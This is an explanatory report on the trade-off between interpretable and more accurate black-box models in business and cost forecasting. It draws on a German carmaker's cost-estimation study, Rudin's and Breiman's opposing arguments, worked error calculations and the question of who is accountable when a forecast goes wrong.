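# Explainability and accuracy in business and cost forecasting, and who answers for model errors

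## What a business forecast is, and what it means to explain one

A business forecast is an estimate of a figure that an organisation needs for planning but does not yet know, such as next quarter's sales, the cost of a product still in design, a bank's future loan losses, or the traffic on a planned road. Companies have long made these estimates with simple formulas and the judgement of experienced staff. Many now also use machine learning, in which a computer fits a model to large amounts of past data. Some of these models are accurate but too complicated for a person to follow, which is a problem for anyone who has to defend a decision based on one or work out who should answer for a forecast that turns out badly wrong.

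*The Management of Direct Material Cost During New Product Development* (Hammann, 2022) describes a German premium carmaker that takes about five years to develop a car. The firm uses target costing, in which planners subtract the profit they want from the price they expect to charge to find the most the car may cost to make. Firms often set the final target between that maximum and the cost of the engineers' current design. At this carmaker, teams drawn from engineering, purchasing, sales and cost control are then responsible for the targets on their own parts.

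Much of the money is committed long before the first car leaves the factory. In *Explainability Versus Accuracy of Machine Learning Models*, a study of how the same firm's cost experts choose between models, Hammann and Wouters (2025) treat 66 months before production as early and 45 months as late, because by 45 months the company has settled many design decisions and supplier agreements. The firm therefore has to estimate what a design will cost years ahead. An estimate that is too high can lead it to drop a car that would have made money, and one that is too low can lead it to sell at a loss.

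Hammann built such an estimate from company records. He derived 461 features, such as engine power or the presence of a head-up display, from parts lists of about 2,500 parts per car and order codes recording each car's equipment, and matched them to the cost of the parts. He trained several models on 135,725 cars of one generation and used the best two to predict the cost of the next, scaling the results up by a factor based on the higher prices the firm expected to charge. The better model missed the total cost by 4.86% on average. The cost controllers' own early estimates missed by 7.29%, but that figure covers only one reference version of each of four cars, so it is weak evidence that the model is more accurate than the controllers. On the cost of separate assemblies, such as the chassis or the engine, the controllers had a lower error than the model (10.47% against 13.98%).

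If the carmaker used this model routinely, a controller would compare its output with the target and take the gap to a development team, whose response would affect drawings, tooling and contracts. Each of these people might want the number explained, but not all would want the same explanation.

### Forecasts, intervals and baselines

A single-number prediction such as "this car will cost €20,000 to make" is a point forecast. It is different from a target or a plan, though people in companies often confuse them. *Choice under uncertainty*, a chapter of Kolassa, Rostami-Tabar and Siemsen's textbook on demand forecasting, gives the example of a firm that expects to sell 100,000 units. The firm might reasonably set its sales staff a target of 110,000 to motivate them, and order 120,000 from the manufacturer in case demand is high.

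A prediction interval is a range that should contain the actual value with a stated probability. If the point forecast is 500 and past errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20, the 95% interval runs from about 461 to 539. Kolassa and his co-authors warn that calculated intervals are often too narrow because they usually leave out the chance that the forecaster picked the wrong model or that conditions will change.

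The interval matters because the best decision often lies well away from the point forecast. The textbook's baker makes bagels for 10 cents, sells them for $1.50, and expects demand of 500 with a standard deviation of 80. Each unsold bagel costs the baker 10 cents, while each missed sale costs $1.40 in profit, so the baker should bake enough to meet all demand on 1.40/(1.40 + 0.10), or about 93%, of days, which is about 618 bagels. On an average day the baker then gives away more than a hundred bagels even though the forecast was fine. When a firm loses money, the cause may be the forecast or the decision made with it, so an inquiry has to examine both.

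A baseline forecast is a simple forecast that a more complex model must beat to justify its use. The simplest is the naive forecast, which repeats the last observed value. Field Nation, an American marketplace for on-site technical work, runs its business on a method not much more elaborate. It takes the value from the same month of last year and adjusts it for recent momentum, according to *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard* (Islam and Mohammed, 2026). The system returns no forecast for customers with less than 13 months of history.

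Baselines can be hard to beat. *Evaluating Forecasting Methods* (2012) cites a 1984 study by Schnaars of yearly sales for 98 consumer products, in which the naive forecast did as well as any of five other extrapolation methods. The same work suggests using the base rate when there is no sales history, as with a new product. The base rate could be the share of new products in that category that succeeded over the past two decades. A weak baseline can make almost any model look good. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) criticizes papers at leading machine-learning conferences, some of them award-winning, for testing long-range forecasts of seasonal data against methods with no seasonal component.

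### Measuring the error

Suppose a firm forecasts four months of sales.

| Month | Actual | Forecast | Error (forecast minus actual) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 105 | +5 |
| 2 | 110 | 100 | −10 |
| 3 | 90 | 95 | +5 |
| 4 | 120 | 110 | −10 |

The average error, which forecasters call the bias, is −2.5, so these forecasts run slightly low. Averaging the errors without their signs gives (5 + 10 + 5 + 10)/4 = 7.5. This is the mean absolute error, which measures how far off the forecasts are regardless of direction. Dividing it by average sales of 105 gives a weighted percentage error of 7.1%, which can be compared between a product that sells hundreds and one that sells millions. Hammann's percentages are of this kind, averaged over the cars or assemblies.

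Many companies instead calculate a percentage error for each month and average those. The result here is close, 7.0%, but the method has problems, which the textbook's chapter on *Error measures* covers. A forecast of 10 against sales of 8 is a 25% error, while a forecast of 8 against sales of 10 is a 20% error, and the percentage is undefined if sales are zero. Months with small sales can also dominate the average, which gives forecasters a reason to forecast low.

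None of these numbers shows whether the model was worth having. Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, proposed the scaled error for this purpose. It divides the model's mean absolute error by the naive forecast's mean absolute error on the data used to build the model. If the naive forecast is off by 10 on average, the scaled error in this example is 7.5/10 = 0.75. A scaled error below one means the model beats the naive forecast. Islam and Mohammed divide instead by the error of a seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from the same month last year and is a tougher and fairer test for a seasonal business.

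Averages also hide the occasional very large miss, which can matter most when a lot of money depends on a single forecast. Squaring the errors before averaging them gives large misses more weight. In one of the textbook's examples, changing one of ten actual values from 10 to 20 raises the mean absolute error from 1 to 1.8 and the mean squared error from 1 to 9. A firm's choice of measure should depend on whether one big error hurts it more than several small ones.

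### The models that recur

Moving averages and exponential smoothing are the oldest and simplest of the common methods. A moving average is the mean of the last few observations. Exponential smoothing also averages past values but gives recent ones more weight. The new estimate is α times the latest actual plus (1 − α) times the previous estimate, with α between 0 and 1. If α is 0.3, the latest month gets a weight of 0.3, the month before gets 0.21, and earlier months get progressively less. Fuller versions track the trend and the season in the same way. Anyone with a spreadsheet can redo the calculation.

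Linear regression multiplies each input by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results. Hammann used it to link prices and costs between car generations, and found that €100 more in net earnings per car went with €48.81 more in material cost. The controllers could check this at once against their rule of thumb of 50%. The fit was nearly perfect, but he had data on only four cars, so the agreement with the rule of thumb is probably better evidence for the result than the fit is.

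Estimation by analogy, also called case-based reasoning, finds the most similar past products and bases the forecast on their costs. Hammann and Wouters rate it as the easiest of their three models to explain. It requires similar past cases and works poorly for products outside the range of past experience.

Gradient-boosted trees are the standard machine learning method for business data. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions ending in a number (does the car have more than four cylinders? is there a head-up display?). Boosting starts with a crude guess, fits a small tree to the errors in that guess, adds a fraction of the tree's output to the forecast, and repeats with the remaining errors. Each tree is easy to read, but the forecast is the sum of all of them, often hundreds, which is too many for a person to follow at once.

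Time-series foundation models are large neural networks pre-trained on many different series, so a firm can apply them to its own data without further training. Islam and Mohammed ran six this way, including three Chronos models and TimesFM. They appeal to firms because they are fast and can work from little local data. Manning, a technical publisher, warns readers of its book on these models to expect less control over what the model can do, higher computing costs, and privacy questions when somebody else hosts it.

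Language models, the technology behind chatbots, can also make forecasts. A user describes the situation in words, and the model returns a number or a probability. The model generates text one piece at a time by drawing at random among likely continuations, so the same question can produce different answers on different runs. A firm that relies on one has to decide which run, or what average of runs, to use as its forecast.

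### Interpretability and explainability

The first three families usually produce interpretable models, whose workings a person can follow directly. Boosted trees, foundation models and language models are black-box models. The usual approach for these is a post-hoc explanation of the output, which a separate method produces after the model has run.

People use the terms in this area inconsistently. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute, which advises bank and insurance supervisors, distinguishes interpretability from explainability. Interpretability is the extent to which a person can understand a model's inner workings, and so how it arrived at an output. Explainability is the extent to which someone can explain to a person why the model gave that output. Under these definitions, every interpretable model is explainable,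 but some explainable models are not interpretable.

The US standards agency NIST reverses the Institute's definitions, using explainability for the "how" and interpretability for the "why". American bank regulators define explainability as how a system uses inputs to produce outputs, which is close to what the Institute calls interpretability. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, focuses on whether the people affected by an outcome can understand how it came about. A supplier that promises an "explainable" forecast may therefore mean any of these things, and a buyer should ask which. This report uses the Institute's definitions.

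Both properties come in degrees. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues expect a supervisor's verdict on a model to be something like "yes, to a certain extent", and the threshold to depend on who is asking and why. They cite research suggesting that people can keep track of only about seven rules at once. A regression with five inputs is easy to follow. One that used all 461 of Hammann's car features would have the same simple form, but few people could explain much of it without help.

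### Three requests that sound alike

A global explanation describes how a forecasting model behaves in general, which is what validators and regulators usually want to know. *Machine Learning-Based Manufacturing Cost Prediction from 2D Engineering Drawings via Geometric Features* (2025) gives an example from a model that estimates the cost of car components from their drawings, often with errors below 10%. Across 13,684 components, the number of ellipses in the drawing and the largest and smallest dimensions were repeatedly among the main drivers of cost. This is useful to a designer thinking about parts in general, but it doesn't explain why one particular bracket got a high estimate.

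A local explanation instead covers a single forecast. When the cost estimate for a car rises, for example, a controller wants to know which inputs changed it and by how much. This can be hard to determine even with a good model. At the carmaker in Hammann's study, a head-up display also requires a special windscreen, and features often come in packages, so a model may attribute some of one feature's cost to another.

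The third request, made once the actual figure is known, is to explain why the forecast was wrong. An accurate account of the model's arithmetic may not help with this. Hammann's model underestimated the cost of electrics in the new generation, with an average error of about 25%. The controllers, who knew the product, attributed the jump to new infotainment technology, the electrification of more components, and parts that had moved into the electrics group from elsewhere. The model was trained on older cars, whose data could not have reflected these changes, and an interpretable model trained on the same data would have lacked the same information. Sometimes a forecast is wrong simply by chance. The textbook points out that it takes a run of forecasts, not a single error, to distinguish a bad method from bad luck.

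### Who answers for a forecast

Accountability is the duty of a named person or body to justify a decision and bear the consequences for it. Liability is a legal obligation to pay for a loss. The carmaker's development teams are accountable for their target costs, and a team that misses its target may have to answer to senior management, but its members do not necessarily owe the company the difference. A contract or court ruling can also make somebody liable who took no part in the decision, such as a consultant who sold the forecast.

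Five parties recur in these arguments. The model builder chooses the data and the method. The validator tests the model and should be independent of the builder. The user uses the output to make a decision and may change it first, a change forecasters call an override. The executive approves the model's use and the spending that follows. Bank supervisors generally place final responsibility with the board and senior management. The outside supplier sells the firm a model or a forecast.

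One person can fill more than one of these roles, and in small firms often does. Hammann built the model at the carmaker and also tested its results, although he took them to the firm's cost experts for comment. An outside supplier complicates things most, because it may treat how its model works as a trade secret and refuse to disclose it. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a 2024 survey by British regulators in which half of the financial firms that responded only partially understood the AI they used, because it came from third parties. Managers at those firms still have to justify the decisions they base on it.

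## The case for interpretable models

The case for interpretable models has four premises: people contest forecasts that move large sums; whoever presents such a forecast has to defend it, test its assumptions and correct it when something is missing; only a model that a person can follow allows all of this; and the accuracy a firm gives up by using one is often small. The first two are fairly easy to accept. People disagree about whether only an interpretable model will do, and about how small the loss of accuracy is.

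### Why forecasts get challenged

A large retailer may run millions of forecasts a day, and a few of them will be badly off. Kolassa (2021), in *Commentary on the M5 forecasting competition*, a response to a contest in predicting Walmart's sales, points out that somebody will then complain, and the forecaster will need a better answer than "what the black box spit out". Kolassa cites research showing that a handful of very bad forecasts can destroy trust in an otherwise good system. Staff then start changing the forecasts or making their own, and the firm loses the system's accuracy. Ganesan (2025), in *Making AI Explainable in Demand Forecasting*, an article for practitioners, argues that executives also need to know how a forecast was produced before they can make good decisions.

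Controllers at the German carmaker face similar questions. One cost controller told Hammann and Wouters that if a new car cost €10 more than the old one, everyone would ask why. Another said the controlling and sales departments argued when the selling price did not cover the estimated cost, and both had to explain their assumptions.

To defend a forecast in a meeting, the presenter has to say which inputs produced it. Testing the forecast means changing an assumption and seeing how far the number moves. Correcting it means adding information the model lacks without counting anything twice. For example, if a controller knows that the next car will have a more expensive infotainment system, a regression formula shows how much, if anything, it already includes for infotainment, while with a black-box model the controller has to guess.

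Kolassa's point supports the need for an answer, but it does not settle which model should supply it. He also thinks the strong record of boosted trees in forecasting contests is genuine. He mentions Shapley values, a method that divides a forecast among its inputs, as a way to explain these models, but finds the results hard for non-experts to read.

### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

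*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) is the classic statement of the stricter view. Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that a post-hoc explanation is usually a second model that approximates the first. If the second model matched the black box everywhere, the firm could use the explanation instead. So the explanation must be wrong somewhere, and the user generally doesn't know where. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong one time in ten. When a forecast fails, staff then have two models to check. An interpretable model avoids this problem because its calculation is the explanation.

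Rudin also counts a model as a black box if its owner keeps it secret, however simple it is, and thinks suppliers have a reason to prefer secrecy. A firm that charges for each prediction would lose its income if customers could copy the formula.

*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) also argues that nobody should use a black box for high-stakes decisions unless it is absolutely necessary, and that it is unclear whether it ever is. It advises trying to build an interpretable model that is as accurate as the black box, which most people who use machine learning never attempt. A firm that has fitted both kinds of model at least knows how much accuracy it would lose by using the interpretable one.

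Rudin's examples come mostly from courts and hospitals, where one wrong prediction can ruin a life. A retailer with thousands of products is in a different position, because many small errors cancel out and it can monitor the average error. A carmaker that makes one cost estimate for a car it will sell for years is closer to Rudin's cases.

### A regression with one wrong coefficient

Suppose a carmaker fits this regression to its past cars:

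material cost = base cost + 470 × advanced display + 190 × camera system + 810 × advanced suspension − 310 × tow bar

Each feature counts as 1 if the car has it and 0 if not, and the amounts are in euros. The first three amounts are close to the average effects that Hammann estimated for one car. The tow bar is invented.

Planners want to add the display and a tow bar to a version that sells 40,000 cars a year. The regression adds €470 for the display and subtracts €310 for the tow bar, so it estimates the extra cost at €160 per car. That total looks plausible and would probably pass. But a controller who reads the formula will question the minus sign, because the firm has to buy and fit the tow bar, which cannot make a car cheaper. If the supplier charges €240 for it, the real increase is €710, and the forecast is too low by €550 per car, or €22 million a year.

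The controller can also work out where the mistake came from. Suppose 80% of the past cars with a tow bar had the basic interior, against 30% of the other cars, and the basic interior costs €1,100 less. The regression has no input for the interior, so the tow bar's coefficient picks up part of that saving. If the other features are spread evenly across both groups, the coefficient comes out at 240 − (0.80 − 0.30) × 1,100 = −310. Typing 240 over it would make the model overestimate the past cars with tow bars by €550 on average, so the controller should instead add the interior as an input and fit the regression again.

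The past errors might never have revealed this, because cars with tow bars really were cheaper. Boosted trees trained on the same records could easily learn the same false saving and spread it across hundreds of trees. Something like this seems to have happened at the real carmaker. Hammann showed the firm's controllers 60 pairs of features that, according to his boosted model, cost more or less together than separately. The controllers found only seven of the pairs plausible, although this was his most accurate model, and they attributed most of the others to the way the company bundles its options.

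The same episode weakens the claim that only an interpretable model allows this kind of checking. The controllers could reject those pairs because Hammann had extracted them from the black box afterwards. He also extracted the average cost of individual features, and the controllers accepted nearly all of them. The exception was the standard differential, which the model put at about €52, far below the price of the part. So a post-hoc method can reveal a wrong number. The regression's advantage is that its coefficients are the numbers the forecast uses, and anyone can see what changing one will do.

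### Why a simple model may lose little

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict, at least for tabular data with meaningful columns. Her evidence includes a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, with records going back to the nineteenth century. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Larger gains came from reading the results, finding faults in the records and false assumptions about them, and starting again, which was harder with complex models.

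Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, offer a theory of why simple models are often nearly as accurate as complex ones. For many data sets, a complex method can produce a large and varied group of models whose error is close to the best, which the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect. Suppose every complex model has a simple one within some distance δ of it, meaning that the two give nearly the same outputs. A short decision tree, for example, can often stand in for a deep one. If we fit as many non-overlapping balls of radius δ as possible inside the group of good models, each ball contains at least one simple model. A larger group has room for more balls, so it must contain more simple models.

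When an outcome is partly random, many different models tend to predict it about equally well, because none can predict the random part. Rudin and colleagues illustrate this with loan data from the American credit-scoring company FICO, on which boosted trees and a single tree with seven end points both predicted default correctly about 72% of the time.

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, limits the claim to noisy problems. Complex networks are better at recognising objects in photographs, which is not a noisy problem because a picture of a chair always contains a chair. Rudin also concedes that straight-line models are often too simple, and counts any model that fits on an index card as simple.

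The carmaker's problem may not be noisy in this sense. The material cost of a car is the sum of the prices of its parts, so two cars with the same equipment should cost nearly the same. Within one generation of cars, Hammann's regression still did almost as well as boosting, with an error of 1.26% against 0.88%. For the next generation, the regression's error rose to 7.86%, against 4.86% for boosting. On a car with €20,000 of material, that three-point difference is €600. Hammann tested only four car models, and the errors varied a good deal between them, but a difference of €600 per car would matter to a firm that sells 100,000 cars.

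The Rashomon effect also limits what a regression can show about a business. On the FICO data, Rudin and colleagues found that models of similar accuracy relied on different inputs. Boosted trees relied most on an outside risk score, and logistic regression relied most on how much of their credit limit people were using. A coefficient therefore shows exactly what the model does, but another regression that fits equally well might divide the cost differently among the inputs, so a presenter who treats the coefficient as a fact about the business is claiming too much.

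### What forty cost experts chose

Hammann and Wouters tested at the carmaker whether people who answer for forecasts want interpretable models. They recruited 40 cost experts, each with at least three years in product controlling. Ten worked on whole cars, ten on assemblies and twenty on parts. Their task was a familiar one, estimating the new cost after the planning team asks for a change to a car in development.

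Each expert read a description of three models, watched short videos of them at work and saw how large the models' errors had been on the company's own data. The expert rated the models, then went through 16 scenarios in random order. For each scenario, the expert marked a point on a scale from 1 (accuracy matters most) to 10 (explainability matters most) and picked one model to use. The 40 experts made 640 choices in all.

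| Model | Measured error | Rated accuracy (1–7) | Rated explainability (1–7) | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case-based reasoning | 13.84% | 3.25 | 6.69 | 27% |
| Linear regression | 10.96% | 4.58 | 6.08 | 47% |
| Gradient boosting | 8.77% | 5.85 | 2.67 | 26% |

The experts knew that boosting was the most accurate, but they chose another model about three times in four. They rated explainability as only slightly more important than accuracy, with an average of 5.68, just above the midpoint of the scale. Regression's popularity makes sense as a compromise, because it achieves more than half of the improvement in accuracy from case-based reasoning to boosting, and the experts found it almost as easy to explain as case-based reasoning.

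The scenarios varied five factors, each with two settings. The table gives the change in the average mark when a scenario moved from the second setting to the first. (Hammann and Wouters coded the settings as −1 and +1, so these figures are double their published coefficients.)

| Factor | Settings compared | Shift towards explainability |
|---|---|---|
| Gap to target cost | 20% over target, against 5% | +0.93 |
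| Development phase | 66 months before production, against 45 | +0.91 |
| Project unpredictability | high, against low | +0.41 |
| Level of the estimate | whole car, against one assembly | +0.29 |
| Earlier version of the car | exists, against does not | −0.19 |

The development phase and the gap to the target cost mattered most. Unpredictability had a smaller effect, which disappeared when Hammann and Wouters looked at the models people picked instead of the marks they gave. The evidence on the level of the estimate is weak. Whether an earlier version existed made no reliable difference to the marks, and that effect has the opposite direction in Hammann's dissertation, which analyses the same experiment. The five factors together explain only about 12% of the variation in the marks. Hammann suspects that five were too many to keep in mind at once, and some participants admitted they had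 concentrated on a few.

The interviews help explain the two strong effects. When an estimate is 20% over target, the firm holds workshops to question every part, and the controller has to know what is driving the cost. The exact size of the gap hardly matters, because something must change anyway. At 5% over, an error of a few points determines whether there is a problem at all. Early in development, the estimate rests on dozens of assumptions that other departments will dispute. Later, the firm sets prices, and one controller warned that a wrong cost could then mean "producing at a loss".

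Experts also required a minimum level of accuracy. One ruled out case-based reasoning for assemblies because its error of roughly 20% was "by far too inaccurate". Another pointed out that boosting has an advantage when a project is unpredictable, because it can price many possible designs quickly, while the simpler models often need adjusting by hand.

Some of the reasons make a weaker case for explainability. One controller put accuracy ahead of explainability for a wholly new car because nobody could challenge the figure. Another said that electronic control units attract few questions, whereas everyone has an opinion on simple parts. These comments suggest that people want explanations where colleagues can argue with the forecast, which is not necessarily where it is most likely to be wrong.

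The study has clear limits. It covers one company, which also paid for it. The experts rated their own experience of machine learning at 2 out of 7 on average. They said which model they would use but did not face the consequences of that choice. Case-based reasoning also resembled what the firm already did when it had an earlier car to work from, so habit may explain some of the experts' support for it.

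The most important limit is that participants saw no post-hoc explanation of the boosted model. Hammann writes that he and Wouters "intentionally presented" it as a black box, and the video showed only its estimated cost. For case-based reasoning, the video showed the most similar past car, how it differed from the new one, and its parts list. For regression, it showed the formula with every coefficient. Participants' choices are good evidence that cost experts dislike a number without reasons, but they cannot show that the same people would reject boosted trees that came with an explanation.

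### Is a long regression any easier to follow?

The usual objection is that regression gets too much credit for being interpretable. The tow bar was easy to spot because the formula had four inputs and each coefficient was an amount in euros. Real regressions are often much longer (the form in Hammann's demonstration had 125 features), and their inputs are often transformed. Suppose a regression predicts the logarithm of cost, with a coefficient of 0.7 on the logarithm of volume, and that coefficient is 0.1 lower at a second factory. Doubling the volume there multiplies cost by 2 to the power of 0.6, an increase of about 52%. Few people at a budget meeting could work that out, and they could not check the 0.1 against a supplier's quote. They would need somebody to explain the model, as they would with boosted trees.

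Rudin could accept nearly all of this. Whether a model is interpretable depends on its field, not on whether it is linear. For data in tables, interpretability often means using few inputs, since people can keep track of only a few items at once. A regression with hundreds of transformed terms does not meet that standard. Long models also make clerical errors more likely. Rudin's example is a risk score used in American courts that needs more than 130 entries. If clerks mistype 1% of them, more than half of the forms will contain an error.

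A model can also capture nonlinear relationships and stay easy to read. A generalized additive model gives each input its own curve or set of steps and adds up the results, so a reader can look up each contribution on a chart. At the carmaker, cost jumps when engine power passes 185, because the car then needs a six-cylinder engine instead of a four-cylinder one. A straight line would smooth out that jump, while a chart with a step in it would match what the controllers already knew.

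Shortening a model can make it less accurate, however. When Hammann cut his boosted model from 461 features to the 20 most important, its error within one generation rose from 0.88% to 2.49%. Some controllers thought 20 inputs acceptable for an early estimate, while others wanted about 70, the number on the firm's own list of key features. Nobody can keep 70 coefficients in mind at once, but a controller can check 70 euro amounts one at a time against what the parts cost, as long as the model simply adds them up.

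## The case for choosing the most accurate model

Some forecasters would choose the model with the smallest errors on data not used to build it, whether or not a person can follow how it works. They think that reading a model is a poor way to find out whether it works. A controller who reads the formula can, however, find a mistake before anyone knows the actual figure.

Zabiulla Mohammed (2025) argues in *Building Trust through Explainability* that explainability helps to build trust, but that a firm should not give up predictive power or business value to get it. Mohammed was answering Trevor Sidery, who argued in the same issue of Foresight, a journal for forecasting practitioners, that people need explainability before they will trust a forecast. Nicolas Vandeput went further than Mohammed in a 2024 panel hosted by Lokad, a supply-chain software company. He said the only way to build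 trust in a forecast, whether from a person or a machine, is to track the accuracy of every step that produced it.

### Testing a model instead of reading it

*Statistical Modeling* (2001), by Leo Breiman, is the classic statement of this case. Breiman had worked as a consultant for thirteen years before joining Berkeley's statistics department, and he thought most statisticians approached prediction the wrong way. They assumed a formula for how the world had produced their data, estimated its coefficients and drew conclusions from them. Breiman preferred to treat the process as unknown and look for any function that predicted well. We can judge a model by comparing its predictions with known outcomes in cases it has not seen, because a model with many parameters can match its training data closely and still predict badly.

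One of Leo Breiman's consulting projects tried to forecast dangerous ozone levels in Los Angeles twelve hours ahead. The team had seven years of data on more than 450 weather variables. They fitted large regressions to the first five years and tested them on the last two. The final model raised too many false alarms, and the project failed. Because the team tested the model on past data, they found the problem before a false alarm led anyone to keep children indoors on a clear day.

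Breiman also thought that a readable model could mislead people about the world. He compared two models on records of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom had died. Predicting that every patient would survive gave an error rate of 20.6%. Logistic regression, whose coefficients doctors are used to reading, lowered this to 17.4%. By coefficient size, its two most important inputs were numbers 7 and 11, but a regression on those two alone had an error of 22.9%, worse than predicting survival for everyone. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, had an error of 12.3%. When Breiman scrambled each input in turn, the forest's error rose most for inputs 12 and 17, and a forest using either one alone had an error of 14.3%. He concluded that the soundest path is to seek "predictive accuracy first, then try to understand why".

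Rudin could use the same example. A logistic regression on input 12 alone had an error of 15.7%, lower than the full regression on all 19 inputs. The forest was still more accurate, but its main practical benefit may have been to lead Breiman to a model simple enough for almost anyone to follow.

Defenders of opaque diagnostic tools in medicine make a similar argument. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and nobody is certain how lithium steadies mood. Some treatments with a convincing rationale have also done harm. Surgeons long performed radical mastectomies because they believed removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that it did not. These defenders say that when people only partly understand the causes of something, careful testing deserves more trust than a plausible explanation.

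Demand for consumer goods is surely a field of this kind. But a test on old sales records, unlike a drug trial, does not assign treatments at random. Markets also change much faster than human bodies, so a ten-year-old aspirin trial is still good evidence, while a new competitor can make last year's forecasting test out of date in a month.

The medical argument also requires that each tool be used only for the task on which somebody has tested it. This matters for the regression with the wrong tow-bar coefficient, which could predict the cost of cars as customers usually order them, but not what adding a tow bar would cost. A firm that followed the rule would also test the model on the second question, for example by comparing its figures with suppliers' quotes.

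### What three points of accuracy are worth

Suppose a retailer has 2,000 products, each with weekly demand of 1,000 units. An interpretable model misses by 10% on average, or 100 units, and a black-box model misses by 7%, or 70 units. Each unit of error costs $5 on average, in lost sales if the forecast was too low or in storage and markdowns if it was too high. The black-box model then saves 30 × $5 = $150 per product per week, or $15.6 million a year across all 2,000 products.

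A manager who keeps the interpretable model in effect pays $15.6 million a year to be able to follow it. That could still be worthwhile, since in the tow-bar example one mistake that a controller could spot in the formula was worth €22 million a year. Both figures are invented, but they suggest that the choice depends on how often someone reading a model would find a mistake that testing would have missed. Hammann and Wouters cite a 2019 study by Baryannis and colleagues, which found that accuracy can matter more, relative to explainability, when wrong predictions are costly.

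The calculation assumes that errors fall equally above and below the actual value and that cost rises in proportion to the error. If either assumption fails, the more accurate model can cost more.

| Assumption | Weekly cost per product, 10% model | Weekly cost per product, 7% model |
|---|---|---|
| Every unit of error costs $5 | $500 | $350 |
| A unit short costs $8 and a unit over costs $2; the 10% model errs equally both ways, the 7% model is always low | $500 | $560 |
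| Each unit of error beyond 200 in a week costs $25; the 10% model always misses by 100, the 7% model by 40 in nine weeks out of ten and by 340 in the tenth | $500 | $630 |

The second case is fairly easy to fix, because a firm that tracks the bias can add the missing units back. The third is harder, since the large misses may have no obvious pattern. In Foresight (2026), Janina Zittel and Milena Petkovic recommend including the firm's own costs in the quantity the model minimises during training, and describe a successful use of this approach in the natural gas sector.

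The saving also assumes that a better forecast leads to a better decision. If the retailer orders in pallets of 500, forecasts of 1,030 and 1,070 both lead it to order two pallets, so the extra accuracy saves nothing. Alexey Tikhonov made this objection on the Lokad panel. In a 2025 Foresight study of three Belgian food companies, Van der Haar, Sagaert and Boute also found that better forecasts did not necessarily lead to better inventory decisions. They found that for products with smoother demand, the companies could save substantially by having a model predict the order quantity directly.

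### Whether the lead is real

The retailer's error figures for the two models, 7% and 10%, come from tests, and such tests are easy to get wrong. *4Cast Lab* (2026), an article about a free forecasting app, reports a trial on 59 series from M4, a large forecasting contest. For each series, the app chose among ten models by testing them on past data, then compared the chosen model with a benchmark on held-back data.

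| | One period ahead | Twelve periods ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen model beat the benchmark | 69% of series | 36% of series |
| The lead was too large to put down to chance | 44% | 8% |
| Best of the ten, picked after seeing the results, beat the benchmark | 78% | 68% |

A supplier that tries ten models and reports only the best one can make a weak method look strong, especially for forecasts well into the future. *Can we create a 'race to the top' for weather forecasts* (2026) describes how this might mislead a buyer. In one hypothetical case, an official pays a startup millions of dollars for rainfall forecasts that are 30% better than a baseline of historical averages, although free models would have been 45% better than the same baseline. In another, an agency chooses a flood model with a reported 30% improvement instead of one with 5%, without knowing that the first model's developers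 used a poor baseline and tested the model on its own training data.

Islam and Mohammed argue that the winner of a forecasting benchmark often depends more on how its designers set it up than on the methods. They cite earlier work on detecting attacks on power systems, in which each of eight evaluation choices changed a result although the models stayed the same. Kolassa (2024) also says in the conference talk *Beyond accuracy* that accuracy is harder to measure than most people believe, and advises forecasters to give some weight to interpretability, robustness and how easily they can find and fix a model's faults.

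None of this directly favours interpretable models, because their accuracy must be measured too. But a firm that can see how its model works has a second source of evidence when the accuracy test is flawed.

### When there is only one decision

The retailer makes 104,000 weekly forecasts a year, so a small average advantage adds up reliably. A government deciding whether to build a tunnel makes one traffic forecast and may never make a comparable one.

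Suppose the two models' errors are independent and normally distributed around zero, with average sizes of 10% and 7% as before. On any single forecast, the better model comes closer to the truth with probability (2/π) × arctan(10/7), or about 61%. It would still make sense for the government to use the better model if it knew which one that was, but a short record may not reveal this. Over four past projects, the better model would come closer on three or more only about half the time.

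Hammann compares boosting with regression on only four car models. The number of cars sold does not make this sample larger, because all cars of a model depend on the same estimate. Hammann and Wouters note that attempts to improve accuracy early in development are sometimes futile, because too much about the design is still unknown.

The Oxford statistician David Cox raised a related objection in a comment published alongside Breiman's paper. He accepted that a black box might be best for short-term economic forecasts or real-time flood forecasts, where the future closely resembles the data. But he added that people often need predictions for conditions quite different from those in the data, such as the future course in Britain of variant CJD, the human form of mad cow disease. He argued that the further a forecast moves from the data, the less anyone can rely on it without some understanding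 of the underlying process.

Breiman, the best-known advocate of choosing models by testing their predictions, allowed an exception when someone has to make a decision with too little data to predict from. In those cases, he wrote, it is reasonable to build a model from whatever data exists, together with common sense and knowledge of the subject. The exception covers cases like a first tunnel under a particular river, or new toll roads, some of which have attracted far less traffic than forecast. Interpretable models have no better track record on such projects, but people can argue about their assumptions one by one before committing the money.

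### Safeguards in place of explanation

Bruce Hoadley, who worked at the credit-scoring company now called FICO, also objected to Breiman's argument, saying that good results on a test sample do not guarantee good results later, because conditions change. Breiman replied that the firm should then refit the model on newer data. This works only if the firm notices the change, so people who favour black-box models rely on continuing checks.

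The most basic check is a rolling test. The firm fits the model to data up to the end of one quarter, forecasts the next quarter, records the errors, adds that quarter to the data and repeats. This copies how the firm will use the model, and shows whether its advantage lasts or came from one lucky period. The firm can also keep a simpler model, called a challenger, forecasting alongside the main one to see whether the complex model still does better.

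Prediction intervals need checking too. If a model's 95% intervals are right, about 10 out of 200 actual values should fall outside them, and 25 would be strong evidence that the intervals are too narrow. Conformal prediction, a popular way to calculate intervals for a black box, sets their width from the model's past errors, so nobody needs to know how the model works. Kolassa warns in Foresight that users should carefully read the conditions on the method's guarantees. The basic version requires future errors to behave like past ones, which is least likely when the market is changing.

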